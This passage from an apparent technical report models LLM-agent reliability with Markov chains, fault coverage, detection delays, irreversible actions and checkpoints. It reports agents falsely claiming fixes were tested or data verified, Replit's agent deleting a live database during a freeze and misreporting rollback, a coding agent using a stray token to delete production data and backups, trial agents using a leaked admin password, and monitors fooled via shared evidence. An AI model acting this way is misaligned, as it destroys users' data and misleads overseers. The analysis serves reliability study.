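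How soon the exponential tail dominates depends on the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest. In the running example, this ratio is 0.6746/0.9954, or 0.68, so the influence of the starting state shrinks by about a third per step. Without recovery, the eigenvalues are 0.97 and 0.95 and the ratio is 0.98, so the influence takes more than 30 steps to shrink by half. The shoulder before exponential decline is therefore shorter for an agent that repairs its errors quickly than for one that leaves them unrepaired.

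If some states cannot reach others, the tail can look different. In the sequence of three equal phases, a factor of n² multiplies the power, and the hazard rises slowly towards its limit of 0.014, reaching 0.007 after 220 steps and 0.011 after 660. In a branch, λ comes from the slowest route, which half the runs never take. Having a single λ also depends on the transition probabilities staying fixed. *An approach to non-homogenous phase-type distributions through multiple cut-points* (2025) keeps the formulas but lets the matrix change at chosen steps, so that a run has one λ up to a cut-point and another after it. An agent whose recovery rate drops halfway through a task would need a model like this.

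### Rising and falling hazards

In the running example, the hazard of a run that starts on track rises from zero towards 0.0046 as the share of surviving runs in error settles at 9.2 per cent. The gap between the hazard and this limit shrinks by a third at each step, from 0.0046 at the first step to 0.0031 at the second and 0.0021 at the third.

The same matrix produces a falling hazard if enough runs start in error. When every run does, the hazard is 0.05 at the first step, 0.037 at the second, 0.027 at the third and 0.006 by the eleventh. If more than the settled share of 9.2 per cent start in error, for example because the agent misread the instructions, the hazard falls from the first step to the plateau, and if fewer do, it rises. With 20 per cent, it starts at 0.01 and more than halves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, found that faults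 mostly enter early, which would fit such a start. But it covered only failed runs, so it is weak evidence of the share of all runs that start in error.

Branches give a falling hazard for another reason. In the branch chain of the table, half the runs face a hazard of 0.025 at every step and half face 0.0025. Neither hazard changes, but the high-hazard runs tend to fail first, so the surviving runs are increasingly the low-hazard ones. After 100 steps, fewer than one in ten surviving runs has the higher hazard. A falling hazard across many runs can therefore come from agents that get safer as they go, from runs that start badly and either recover or fail early, or from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and the failure times alone look much the same in each case.

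### Success against budget and success against length

The probability that an agent finishes a given task within d steps cannot fall as d increases, because a larger budget never takes away a success. With constant rates, the probability that the agent finishes a task falls as the task gets longer. The curves for these two quantities have similar names. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* calls its d-step reliability a "reliability decay curve", a name from the benchmark literature, although it computes cumulative success, which rises with d. A reader who mistook this curve for one of success against task length would misinterpret the agent's improvement with more time.

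The shape of the budget curve depends on the task. In the two-state chain, each extra step adds less than the one before, because fewer runs are still on track to use it. For a task of exactly 100 units, the curve stays at zero for 99 steps, then climbs steeply and levels off at 0.60. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* interprets a steepening curve as a sign of a barrier, such as a tool's reply that the agent needs before it can go on; in the 100-unit task, the barrier is the amount of work.

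Using the same step limit for all tasks mixes the two curves. The table uses the running example, in which each unit takes one step when nothing goes wrong.

| Units in the task | Success, no step limit | Success, limit of 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 110 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 120 | 0.54 | 0.026 |
| 121 | 0.54 | 0 |

The agent's error and recovery rates are the same throughout. Its apparent decline at around 100 units in the column with the limit occurs because the limit leaves too little room to repair errors.

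Scoring rules can flatten a length curve, just as limits can steepen it. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on chains of dependent API requests, success falls only from about 84 per cent for chains of two subtasks to 74.4 per cent for chains of twenty. Multiplying the success rates for the separate subtasks predicts 41.4 per cent at twenty. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checks the final subtask and the earlier results that later ones depend on. An agent can get other intermediate results wrong without failing the chain, so the curve omits some errors that the multiplied rates include.

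### A Markov model of written reasoning

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, applies an absorbing chain to chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps a language model writes before answering. The states are stages of the reasoning, divided into correct and erroneous ones, and the final answers are absorbing. The error rate ε is the largest probability, over all correct states, of moving to an erroneous one.

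The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, that ε is below one half, and that every transient state can reach every other. Guo calls the first assumption a modelling choice, since a language model conditions each step on all the preceding text.

The main result is that a chain of n steps gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is the multiplicative baseline used as an upper bound. For a 12-step legal question with ε = 0.03, the bound is 31 per cent. The proof counts an answer as correct only if every step was correct. The bound also holds for a model that corrects itself, because runs without any error still succeed, but it becomes loose. In the running example, which has the same error rate, only 13 per cent of runs are in error or have failed after 12 steps.

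Guo describes the limit as exact when errors are independent and the model writes a single line of reasoning without correcting itself. This is hard to reconcile with the third assumption. If every transient state can reach every other, a model that has made an error has some chance of returning to a correct state, so the limit cannot be exact for chains long enough to allow this. The thesis also proves a lower limit of nearly the same form, but it applies to some worst-case problem, so it does not bound the error on ordinary ones.

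Guo's checks only partly support this. On artificial tasks built with independent errors, the formula was within 5 per cent of the measured error whenever n × ε was below 1, which confirms the arithmetic. On natural tasks the curve had the right shape, but the constants could be off by a factor of two or three. Taking a majority vote over three candidates from the model at each step should have cut the error on the legal question to at most 3.2 per cent, but Guo measured 4.7 per cent and attributes the excess to candidates that make the same mistakes.

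The thesis also derives a rule for when the model should stop reasoning, but the rule's guarantee holds only after the chain has run long enough that its starting state no longer matters. Guo grouped similar internal states of an 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and obtained about 120 reasoning states and a settling time of about 55 steps. Solutions averaged 12.4 steps, so the full guarantee covers about 4 per cent of them.

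## Fault coverage and the delay before an error is noticed

The chains so far use a single number, the coverage c, for the chance that an agent repairs an error before it becomes permanent. This number combines the agent's ability to notice an error with its ability to fix it, and the error can do lasting damage before it is noticed or while it is being fixed. Designers of fault-tolerant computers, which keep working when a part breaks, faced the same problem in the 1960s, and the word "coverage" comes from their field.

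### Coverage in fault-tolerant computers

A spare part helps a computer only if the computer detects that the first part has failed and switches to the spare. Bavuso (1979), in *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, traces the idea of assigning a probability to this to a 1967 report on self-repairing computers that Roth, Bouricius, Carter and Schneider wrote for the US Air Force. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, define coverage as the probability that a system recovers when a fault occurs.

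Bavuso, who worked at NASA on computers for flight control, divides coverage into detecting a fault, finding the part responsible, and recovering, for example by switching to a spare. If any of these goes wrong, engineers usually count the whole system as failed. His main worry was latent faults, which are present but not yet detected. In one experiment he describes, a simulated computer ran six small programs while the experimenters introduced one fault at a time. They counted a fault as detected if it changed the program's output, and detected between 36 and 59 per cent of the faults, depending on the program. Detection depended mostly on which instructions a program used and how often, and the program's length made little difference.

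The experimenters' model for these data assumed that some faults would never be detected and that the others had an exponentially distributed waiting time until detection. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) generalize this in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describing coverage as a curve, C(t), the probability that the system has dealt with a fault by time t. The curve rises with t but usually levels off below one, because some faults never get the right response. Simpler models use the value at which it levels off as a constant coverage. How fast the curve rises also matters if a second fault can arrive, or damage can occur, before the system has dealt with the first fault.

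### A duplicated system with repair

Systems are usually duplicated so that it takes two faults to stop them. Arnold (1973), in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, pointed out that some single faults generally still stop a duplicated system, and that even a few such faults can severely shorten its average life.

Each unit fails at a rate of f per hour, and a technician repairs a failed unit at a rate of m per hour. When one unit fails, the other takes over with probability c, and otherwise the system goes down. It also goes down if the second unit fails before the technician has repaired the first. Let T₂ be the average remaining life with both units working, and T₁ the average with one. Then

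T₂ = 1/(2f) + c × T₁,

T₁ = 1/(f + m) + m/(f + m) × T₂.

The first failure comes after 1/(2f) hours on average, because either unit can fail. With one unit left, the next event comes after 1/(f + m) hours on average, and it is a repair with probability m/(f + m). Solving the two equations gives

T₂ = (f(1 + 2c) + m) / (2f(f + m(1 − c))).

Suppose each unit fails once in 1,000 hours on average, so f = 0.001. The table gives the system's average life in hours.

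| Coverage c | Repair takes 10 hours (m = 0.1) | Repair takes 1 hour (m = 1) | Instant repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,500 | 501,500 | unlimited |
| 0.99 | 25,700 | 45,600 | 50,000 |
| 0.9 | 4,670 | 4,960 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With perfect coverage, repairing ten times faster makes the system last almost ten times longer. At a coverage of 0.9, it adds only 6 per cent. Faster repair cannot make up for missing coverage because a repair helps only if the system is still running when the technician arrives. As the repair rate m grows, the average life approaches 1/(2f(1 − c)), the average wait for the first uncovered failure. First failures come every 500 hours on average, and at c = 0.9 one in ten is uncovered, so the limit is 5,000 hours. Even with ten-hour repairs, uncovered first failures cause 92 per cent of the breakdowns. Arlat and colleagues observe that in fault-tolerant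 systems generally, running out of spares is usually a much smaller risk than mishandling the first fault.

The bottom row holds for any f and m. A second unit doubles the number of first failures, so a system that covers only half of them lasts exactly as long as a single unit, and with lower coverage the second unit shortens the system's life. Bavuso reports a related result from a model of a flight-control computer with many processors and memories. A version with ten memory modules was more likely to fail within ten hours than one with eight, because the model counted any second fault during a recovery as a system failure, and adding modules made such a fault more likely.

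After its first failure, the system returns to two working units with probability c × m/(f + m). The first factor is the chance of responding correctly to the failure, and the second is the chance of repairing the unit in time. An agent's coverage is also a product of two factors.

### Hidden and noticed errors

We can separate noticing an error from repairing it by splitting the error state into a hidden state, in which the agent does not know that anything is wrong, and a noticed state. Let v be the chance per step that the agent notices a hidden error, and w the chance per step that it finishes repairing a noticed one. The damage rate b applies in both states.

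| From | To on track | To hidden | To noticed | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 1 − q | q | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden | 0 | 1 − v − b | v | b |
| Noticed | w | 0 | 1 − w − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent leaves the hidden state by noticing with probability v/(v + b), and it leaves the noticed state by repairing with probability w/(w + b). Its coverage is therefore

c = v/(v + b) × w/(w + b).

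If the running example's r of 0.25 describes only the repair, and the agent notices errors at the same rate, then v = w = 0.25. This lowers c from 0.83 to 0.69 and the half-life from 135 to 74 work units. The slower stage limits the half-life, however fast the other one is. An agent with v = 0.05 notices only half of its errors in time, so its half-life would be 45 units even if it repaired every noticed error instantly.

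The formula treats noticing and repairing alike only because the damage rate b is the same in both states. The rate may be lower after noticing, because the agent can stop building on an error it knows about. Until then, later work comes to depend on the mistake, and any state the agent saves includes it. If noticed errors did no further damage, c would be the chance of noticing in time.

### A fixed detection delay

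A constant rate v assumes that the agent may notice an error at any step with the same chance. Often, though, an error comes to light only when something particular happens, such as a test that runs at a set point. Suppose therefore that every error stays hidden for exactly L steps, and that the agent then notices it and always repairs it. The error has to get through L steps without becoming permanent, so

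c = (1 − b)^L.

| Detection delay L | Coverage at b = 0.05 | Half-life in work units | Chance of no error in the last L steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 449 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 99 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 35 | 0.54 |

The approximation 0.69/h gives half-lives of about 460, 100 and 36 units. An agent that repairs nothing has a half-life of 23 units, so an agent that repairs every error it notices, but notices each one 20 steps late, can take on tasks only about one and a half times as long.

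The last column shows a loss that the half-life does not reflect. An agent that hands in its work as soon as it completes the last unit cannot notice an error from the final L steps. With a delay of 20 steps, 46 per cent of runs that were on track 20 steps before the end make such an error. This lowers success by the same factor at every task length and leaves the half-life unchanged, so a plot of success against length would not distinguish it from errors present from the start. A thorough check before handing in removes most of this loss.

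The average delay alone does not determine c either. An agent with v = 0.05 would take 20 steps on average to notice an error if no damage came first, and it notices half of its errors in time. An agent that always takes exactly 20 steps notices 36 per cent in time. The first agent does better because it notices some errors almost immediately, which raises c by more than its slower catches lower it. If an agent never notices three errors in ten, c cannot exceed 0.7 and the half-life cannot exceed 75 units, however quickly it notices the others.

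### Checks at regular intervals

Many agents run tests or review their work at intervals. If a check takes place every k steps, an error is about equally likely to have occurred at any step since the last one, so it waits between 1 and k steps. Averaging (1 − b)^L over those delays gives the coverage of a perfect check:

c = (1 − b)(1 − (1 − b)^k) / (kb).

At b = 0.05 this is 0.86 for a check every 5 steps and 0.61 for a check every 20.

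Real checks miss some errors. A check that misses 40 per cent may miss them at random, so that an error missed once still has a 60 per cent chance of being caught next time, or it may miss the same 40 per cent every time. The table gives the half-life in work units for both cases, with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, assuming the agent repairs every error a check finds.

| Steps between checks | Perfect check | Misses 40% at random | Always misses the same 40% |
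|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 449 | 278 | 52 |
| 5 | 160 | 89 | 47 |
| 20 | 58 | 39 | 36 |

Frequent checking largely makes up for random misses but hardly helps with systematic ones. In the last column, checking twenty times as often raises the half-life only from 36 to 52 units. Checks also take time. If each check takes one step, checking every 5 steps turns a 100-unit task into 120 steps, which would leave no steps for repairs within the 120-step limit discussed earlier.

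An agent that reviews its own work is likely to be close to the last column, because it reads the same information, and may hold the same mistaken beliefs, as when it made the error. Wang and colleagues give the chance that two checks both miss an error as the first check's miss rate times the second check's miss rate on the errors the first one missed. If two checks each miss 40 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, 16 per cent of errors get through. If the second check instead misses nine tenths of what the first missed, 36 per cent get through, so the second check adds very little. The second check's overall accuracy does not show which case applies.

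A second check by a different model can still miss an error if both models rely on the same source. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4 per cent.

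They also describe a team of agents fixing a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, that made a slider block other controls. One agent wrote a test that opened an interactive window, so the only output was a message about fonts. It noted that somebody would have to operate the plot by hand. It nevertheless reported that the problem "has been resolved", and ended with a remark that the output was only an example. After reading the report, the planning agent declared that the solution "has been tested" and closed the task. In the chain, this run was still in the hidden state (or on track by luck), but its log would show a completed check even though the fix was never really tested.

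### Loud and quiet failures

How often agents notice a problem depends heavily on whether they get an explicit signal, such as an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this by breaking the tools that agents use. It used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. In each fault trial, the test software was set to introduce one fault, usually early in the run. Three kinds of fault returned an explicit error message: a timeout, a tool that was no longer available, and a renamed parameter. The fourth returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number off by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing.

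Kraishan tested six models, with one reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and one ordinary model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Of the 1,920 trials, 1,694 were usable. A language model that was not told whether there had been a fault read the tool's result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched Kraishan's on 86 per cent of the 92 trials that Kraishan also coded by hand.

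| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error message | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

The rates for the three kinds of error message were within a point of each other, although the agent has to respond differently to each. In the chain, most runs move straight to the noticed state after an error message, but about two in five stay in the hidden state after a plausible wrong value.

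The bottom row gives the rate of false alarms. If agents raised these alarms equally often with and without a fault, they would have flagged about a quarter of the wrong values by accident. Correcting for this lowers the detection rates to about 44 per cent for wrong values and 88 per cent for explicit errors. The correction assumes that the alarms are unrelated to the fault, which the trials don't show.

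False alarms can also cause errors and extra work. Suppose the agent in the running example checks its work after every step, 27 per cent of sound steps raise an alarm, and the agent spoils sound work in one in ten of these false alarms while trying to fix it. Its error rate would nearly double, from 0.03 to about 0.057, and the half-life under a perfect check would fall from 449 to about 230 units, without counting the steps used for needless repairs. Dugan and Trivedi found a comparable effect in computer hardware, where attempting recovery can make a system less reliable unless error detection is nearly perfect.

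The reasoning models treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. Three pairs of models are too few to establish these results for reasoning models in general, and one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so they never ran. For the Claude pair, Kraishan also added an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent.

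By the product formula, noticing more errors should raise the recovery rate, provided that the agent can repair what it notices. In Kraishan's raw figures, the agent recovered in 55.6 per cent of trials where it noticed the error and 55.7 per cent where it didn't. These figures combine different kinds of fault, and wrong values were noticed least often but were among the easiest to recover from. For faults of the same kind, noticing the error was associated with better recovery, but the association became weaker and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also held the model fixed.

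The definition of recovery explains part of this. A run counted as recovered if it left the simulated services in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model, and even two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3 per cent of the time. The corrupted results changed what the agent read but not the services themselves, so an agent could give the user a wrong figure and still count as recovered. Kraishan's data measure the agent's first reaction, so they are better evidence of whether an agent notices an error at once than of L or the damage that an unnoticed error does later.

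### Evidence in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues examined the logs of 95 failed runs to see whether faults were noticed and repaired. The runs came from two public collections, mostly of question-answering tasks, and involved six multi-agent systems. A separate instance of Claude, a language model, read each run in full and looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. It recorded where the fault arose, whether anything in the log contradicted it, who noticed, and what they did.

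In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the fault entered at a median of 0.18 of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of these it was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they had it available but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. In one of those 19, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

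An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs (31 per cent). The flag came from the agent that had made the error or the one coordinating the work in 17 of these runs, from a tool or checker in 9, and from another agent in 3. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four responses removed part of the fault, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind the error, so the same loop came back in another form.

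This zero can't be used to estimate how often agents repair errors, because Wang and colleagues' selection guarantees it. They studied only failed runs and recorded in each one a fault that led to the failure, which excluded any fault that an agent had fully removed. Even these runs contain signs of successful repairs. People had earlier marked the decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs, and in 11 the annotator placed the fault later than they had. In most of those 11, the agents had repaired the mistake that people marked, and a different error caused the failure.

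The figure of 31 per cent doesn't measure how often agents notice their errors either. An agent that notices 31 per cent of its errors and repairs none of them has a coverage of zero, and it has noticed 31 per cent of the errors that end its runs. An agent that notices 80 per cent of its errors and repairs 89 per cent of those has a coverage of 0.71, but it has also noticed about 31 per cent of the errors that become permanent, because it repaired most of the ones it noticed. A collection that contained only failures would therefore give the same figure for both agents.

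The annotation is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human annotators using the same form, and the annotator rated its confidence as high in only 38 runs. It placed the origin of the error within one step of the human label in 52 of the 88 runs. The finding that contrary evidence was often available is easier to check, because every entry refers to a specific place in the log.

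The annotator also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough to correct 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated the mistake. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared. These judgements are based on reading the logs, and nobody restored and reran the agents to test them.

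## Irreversible actions

In the three-state chain, every failure begins as an error that the agent had at least one step to repair. An agent that emails a patient's medical file to the wrong person cannot repair the error. To include such mistakes, the chain needs a direct transition from on track to failed, and the modeller needs a rule for which actions can cause it.

### What makes an action irreversible

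An action is irreversible if the agent, with the permissions it has, cannot restore what it changed or provide an acceptable equivalent at a reasonable cost and before the deadline. The same action can therefore be reversible for one agent and irreversible for another. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write that state back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive. *Learning to Undo* (2025), which covers agents that learn by trial and error, adds a deadline, counting an action as reversible only if the agent returns to the earlier state within a fixed number of steps.

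A sent message breaks the condition about outsiders as soon as somebody reads it, even if the stored copy is deleted. Sending the wrong time for a meeting and sending the medical file are therefore both irreversible, but a second message can correct the meeting time, and nothing can repair the task after the file is read. Only sending the file is a permanent failure, so u should count only the wrong irreversible actions that lose the task.

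Whether an agent can restore a deleted database depends on the database system and on who can access the backup. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models database tasks that contained traps, such as a vague request to clean up test data. Under default settings, the agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials on Cassandra and 59 of 432 on PostgreSQL. Automatic snapshots recovered all the Cassandra losses, but PostgreSQL has no undo by default, so all 59 of its losses were permanent. ClickHouse, also in the study, can restore a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, after which the loss is permanent.

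In more than half of the trials with permanent loss, the agents had deleted only a backup copy. The original rows survived, but without the backup, the next mistake with them would be irreversible.

A refundable payment is reversible in a weaker sense, since the user may lose a fee. Waghmare and Sufi call such an action compensable if the cost is bounded and known in advance and the user accepts the difference. *POLAR* (2026) is a system that scores agents' tool calls by how fully they can be undone. It deducts points for whatever the compensation doesn't restore, and gives a time-limited reversal a score of zero once the time has run out.

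An agent can withdraw a published software package, but not the copies that other people have already installed, and it may not know whether any exist. No one can reverse a missed deadline. *Revisable by Design* leaves elapsed time out of the agent's state because lost time doesn't affect the choice of what to undo. A Markov chain that predicts whether a run will succeed needs to include elapsed time, because an error that the agent could repair an hour before the deadline makes the run fail an hour after it.

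*When to Ask for Help* (2022), which also studies agents that learn by trial and error, points out that every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too, so finding the first irreversible state is enough to label every state in a run. The failed state in the chain is absorbing for the same reason.

### The direct failure rate

With u = 0.001, the on-track row of the running example becomes 0.969 for staying on track, 0.03 for entering the error state and 0.001 for failing at once. In the earlier formula for s, the chance of completing a work unit, 1 − q − u takes the place of 1 − q, because the agent now gets the unit right straight away with that chance:

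s = (1 − q − u)/(1 − qc).

The chance of losing a unit for good is 1 − s = (u + q(1 − c))/(1 − qc). Better recovery shrinks the second term in the numerator but does not change u. If the agent repairs every recoverable error, c is 1 and the loss per unit is u/(1 − q). The half-life is then about 0.69(1 − q)/u, which is below 0.69/u. The table gives half-lives in work units for q = 0.03.

| Direct failure rate u | c = 0 | c = 0.83 (running example) | c = 0.92 | c = 1 |
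|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 135 | 269 | unlimited |
| 0.0001 | 23 | 132 | 259 | 6,700 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 112 | 192 | 670 |
| 0.005 | 19 | 67 | 90 | 134 |

The rows differ little for an agent that never recovers, because its ordinary errors end the run first. In the running example, setting u = 0.001 lowers the half-life from 135 to 112 units. Only one wrong step in 31 is then irreversible, but these steps cause a sixth of all failures. At a coverage of 0.92, their share rises to two in seven. An agent with perfect recovery and u = 0.005 has about the same half-life as the running example with u = 0.

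The same kind of irreversible action can count towards either u or b. Suppose an agent pays the wrong supplier. If it had the right details but picked the wrong name from a list, it was on track until that step, and the payment counts towards u. If it copied a wrong account number into its notes twenty steps earlier, it was in error for twenty steps and could have noticed at any of them, so the payment counts towards b. Faster error detection prevents some of the payments counted in b but none of those counted in u.

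### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze that forbade any changes. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The deletion was reversible, and he was able to recover the data.

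The agent's explanation was that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. If so, it misread an empty result and acted on the misreading, which is failure through b. But this explanation is weak evidence, because the agent was wrong about the rollback.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, also deleted the backups stored with the database in the same call. Kaya and colleagues report that the agent had run into a credential mismatch while working on a test environment and had found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was valid for the whole account, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published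 by the cloud provider, Railway. Railway's website let customers undo such a deletion for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted the data immediately.

Railway restored the data from off-site backups, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). By then PocketOS had suffered a 30-hour outage. Railway could reverse the deletion, but the agent could not. The run is therefore a failure in a chain that covers only the agent, but a slow and expensive repair in one that includes the provider's staff.

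Whether this was u or b depends on when the agent went wrong. If it had believed for several steps that the database was disposable, it was already in the error state and had time to check. If it formed that belief in the same step as the call, it failed directly. The answer may also depend on how finely the modeller divides the run into steps.

### How often agents act irreversibly

The largest count comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents through its public API and had Claude classify them. About 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each call independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, 55 per cent of runs with 100 calls would contain at least one irreversible call.

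Most irreversible actions are correct, so u is smaller than the share of calls that are irreversible. It is roughly that share multiplied by the proportion of irreversible actions that are wrong and taken by on-track agents. Nobody has measured that proportion for the calls in Anthropic's sample. If it were 3 per cent, the same as q in the running example, u would be 0.00024, or one direct failure in about 4,200 calls, and the half-life could not exceed about 2,900 units. For u to be 0.001, one irreversible action in eight would have to be wrong. Agents may well be more careful with irreversible actions than with others, or less careful if they don't recognise them.

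If the labels are right, the share sets a rough upper limit on u of 0.008 per call. That limit is too loose to be very useful, since it allows any half-life above about 85 units. The share is also an average over very different agents. An agent that edits code in a test environment may never act irreversibly, while one that answers customers may do so every few calls. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, and deployments that make many calls in a row are overrepresented.

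Anthropic analysed each call in isolation and could not reconstruct the run around it, so the data do not show whether an earlier error led to the call. It also could not separate real work from tests. To estimate u, someone would have to check a sample of irreversible calls and decide whether each was wrong and whether the run had been sound until then.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software, and labelled 21.5 per cent of them irreversible. The irreversible share of the calls agents make may differ, because an agent may call a harmless search tool hundreds of times for each message it sends. The labels are also drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with an AI system's help and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools and were more severe for 67.

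Any estimate of the irreversible share will also go out of date quickly. Stein (2026) found in *How are AI agents used?* that tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27 to 65 per cent of agent tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of these tools do things like editing files, which an agent can often undo, so the irreversible share may not have risen as fast.

The database trials come closer to giving a failure rate. Under default settings, 3.0 to 16.8 per cent of runs ended in permanent loss, depending on the model. But Kaya and colleagues designed most of the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these figures overstate the risk of ordinary work. Incident reports come from ordinary work, but they don't give a failure rate because they leave out the number of correct actions.

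A single rate u also counts a wrongly cancelled booking and a lost database as the same event. Rabanser and colleagues measure how often agents break a rule separately from how severe the harm is. They keep both out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that is safe 99 per cent of the time.

### Controls on u and b

Asking a person to confirm an action is the most direct control on u, because the check comes before a step that can't be repaired. If the person stops nine in ten of the wrong irreversible actions, and the agent must then repair each stopped action like any other error, u in the running example falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, q rises to 0.0309, and the half-life goes from 112 to 128 units. Confirmation works less well against b, because the person sees a payment with a plausible amount and name, and the error that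 made it wrong may have happened twenty steps earlier.

Confirmation also has to come before the action. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents had to decide whether to cancel something when a tool had returned only some of the matching records. In 63 per cent of the runs where the model Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, its final message mentioned the other match, after the cancellation had gone through.

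Many agents make tool calls without asking the user to confirm. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. But *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports that four programs and toolkits for running agents (Cline, LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel) by default neither ask the user before a call nor pass on a server's request for confirmation. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default on the grounds that the program running the agent will ask, so the user is not asked at all if that program is one of these four with default settings.

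The burden of asking explains some of this. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, and found that a rule of asking before every change would have interrupted them 1,895 times. Only 118 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a question. Users also ask for less confirmation as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, a person was involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex, and both figures are upper bounds.

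Delayed commitment lets the agent act at once but postpones the effect. This turns some direct failures into repairable errors, which lowers u and raises q. It also allows more time to catch an action based on an earlier error. If someone notices the mistake with probability 0.05 per step, a 20-step window catches 64 per cent of wrong actions and a 60-step window catches 95 per cent. Since the PocketOS deletion, Railway has also applied its 48-hour delay to calls from agents. The delay helps only if someone checks during those 48 hours, and it is unsuitable for actions that must take effect immediately.

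In a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, the agent can delete anything without harming the original, and both u and b are low. The risk moves to when somebody copies the result out, because any error still unnoticed is copied with it. That loss, like the loss from errors made just before an agent hands in its work, does not shorten the half-life. The sandbox must also block access to systems outside it. Replit's agent could reach the live database while working in development, and the company responded by automatically separating the two.

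Limits on permissions work in both states, since the system refuses a forbidden action whether or not the agent knows it is wrong. Kaya and colleagues gave the agents the restricted rights that database vendors recommend. On Valkey, the share of trials that permanently lost original data fell from 11 per cent to zero, because nearly all of these losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted agents could not run. On PostgreSQL, the number of such trials stayed at 21 out of 432, because the agents could still delete rows. In 6 of 36 paired trials on the PostgreSQL free-space task, the database refused to let the agent empty or drop a table, and the agent deleted rows from it instead.

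Restrictions that permit correct deletions can also permit wrong ones. A clean-up meant for test data but run on production data got past both the restricted rights and a filter that blocked dangerous commands, because the agent was allowed to do each part of it. The restrictions also apply only to the agent's own account. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted rights, the agent used an administrator's password that the experimenters had left in a table.

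## Checkpoints, rollback and undo

Railway could return PocketOS's data because it held a copy that the agent could not delete. An agent can also save copies of its own work as it goes. A saved state is called a checkpoint, and returning to one is called a rollback. An agent that ruins its work loses only what it has done since the last checkpoint. This greatly reduces the work needed to finish long tasks if the agent notices its failures and has a fair chance of doing better the second time.

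### The cost of starting again

Suppose that each step fails with probability 0.02, that the agent notices every failure at once, and that a failure destroys all work since the last saved state. Without checkpoints, the agent has to get all n steps right in a row. Each step succeeds with probability s = 0.98, and E(n) is the average number of steps it takes to finish n in a row.

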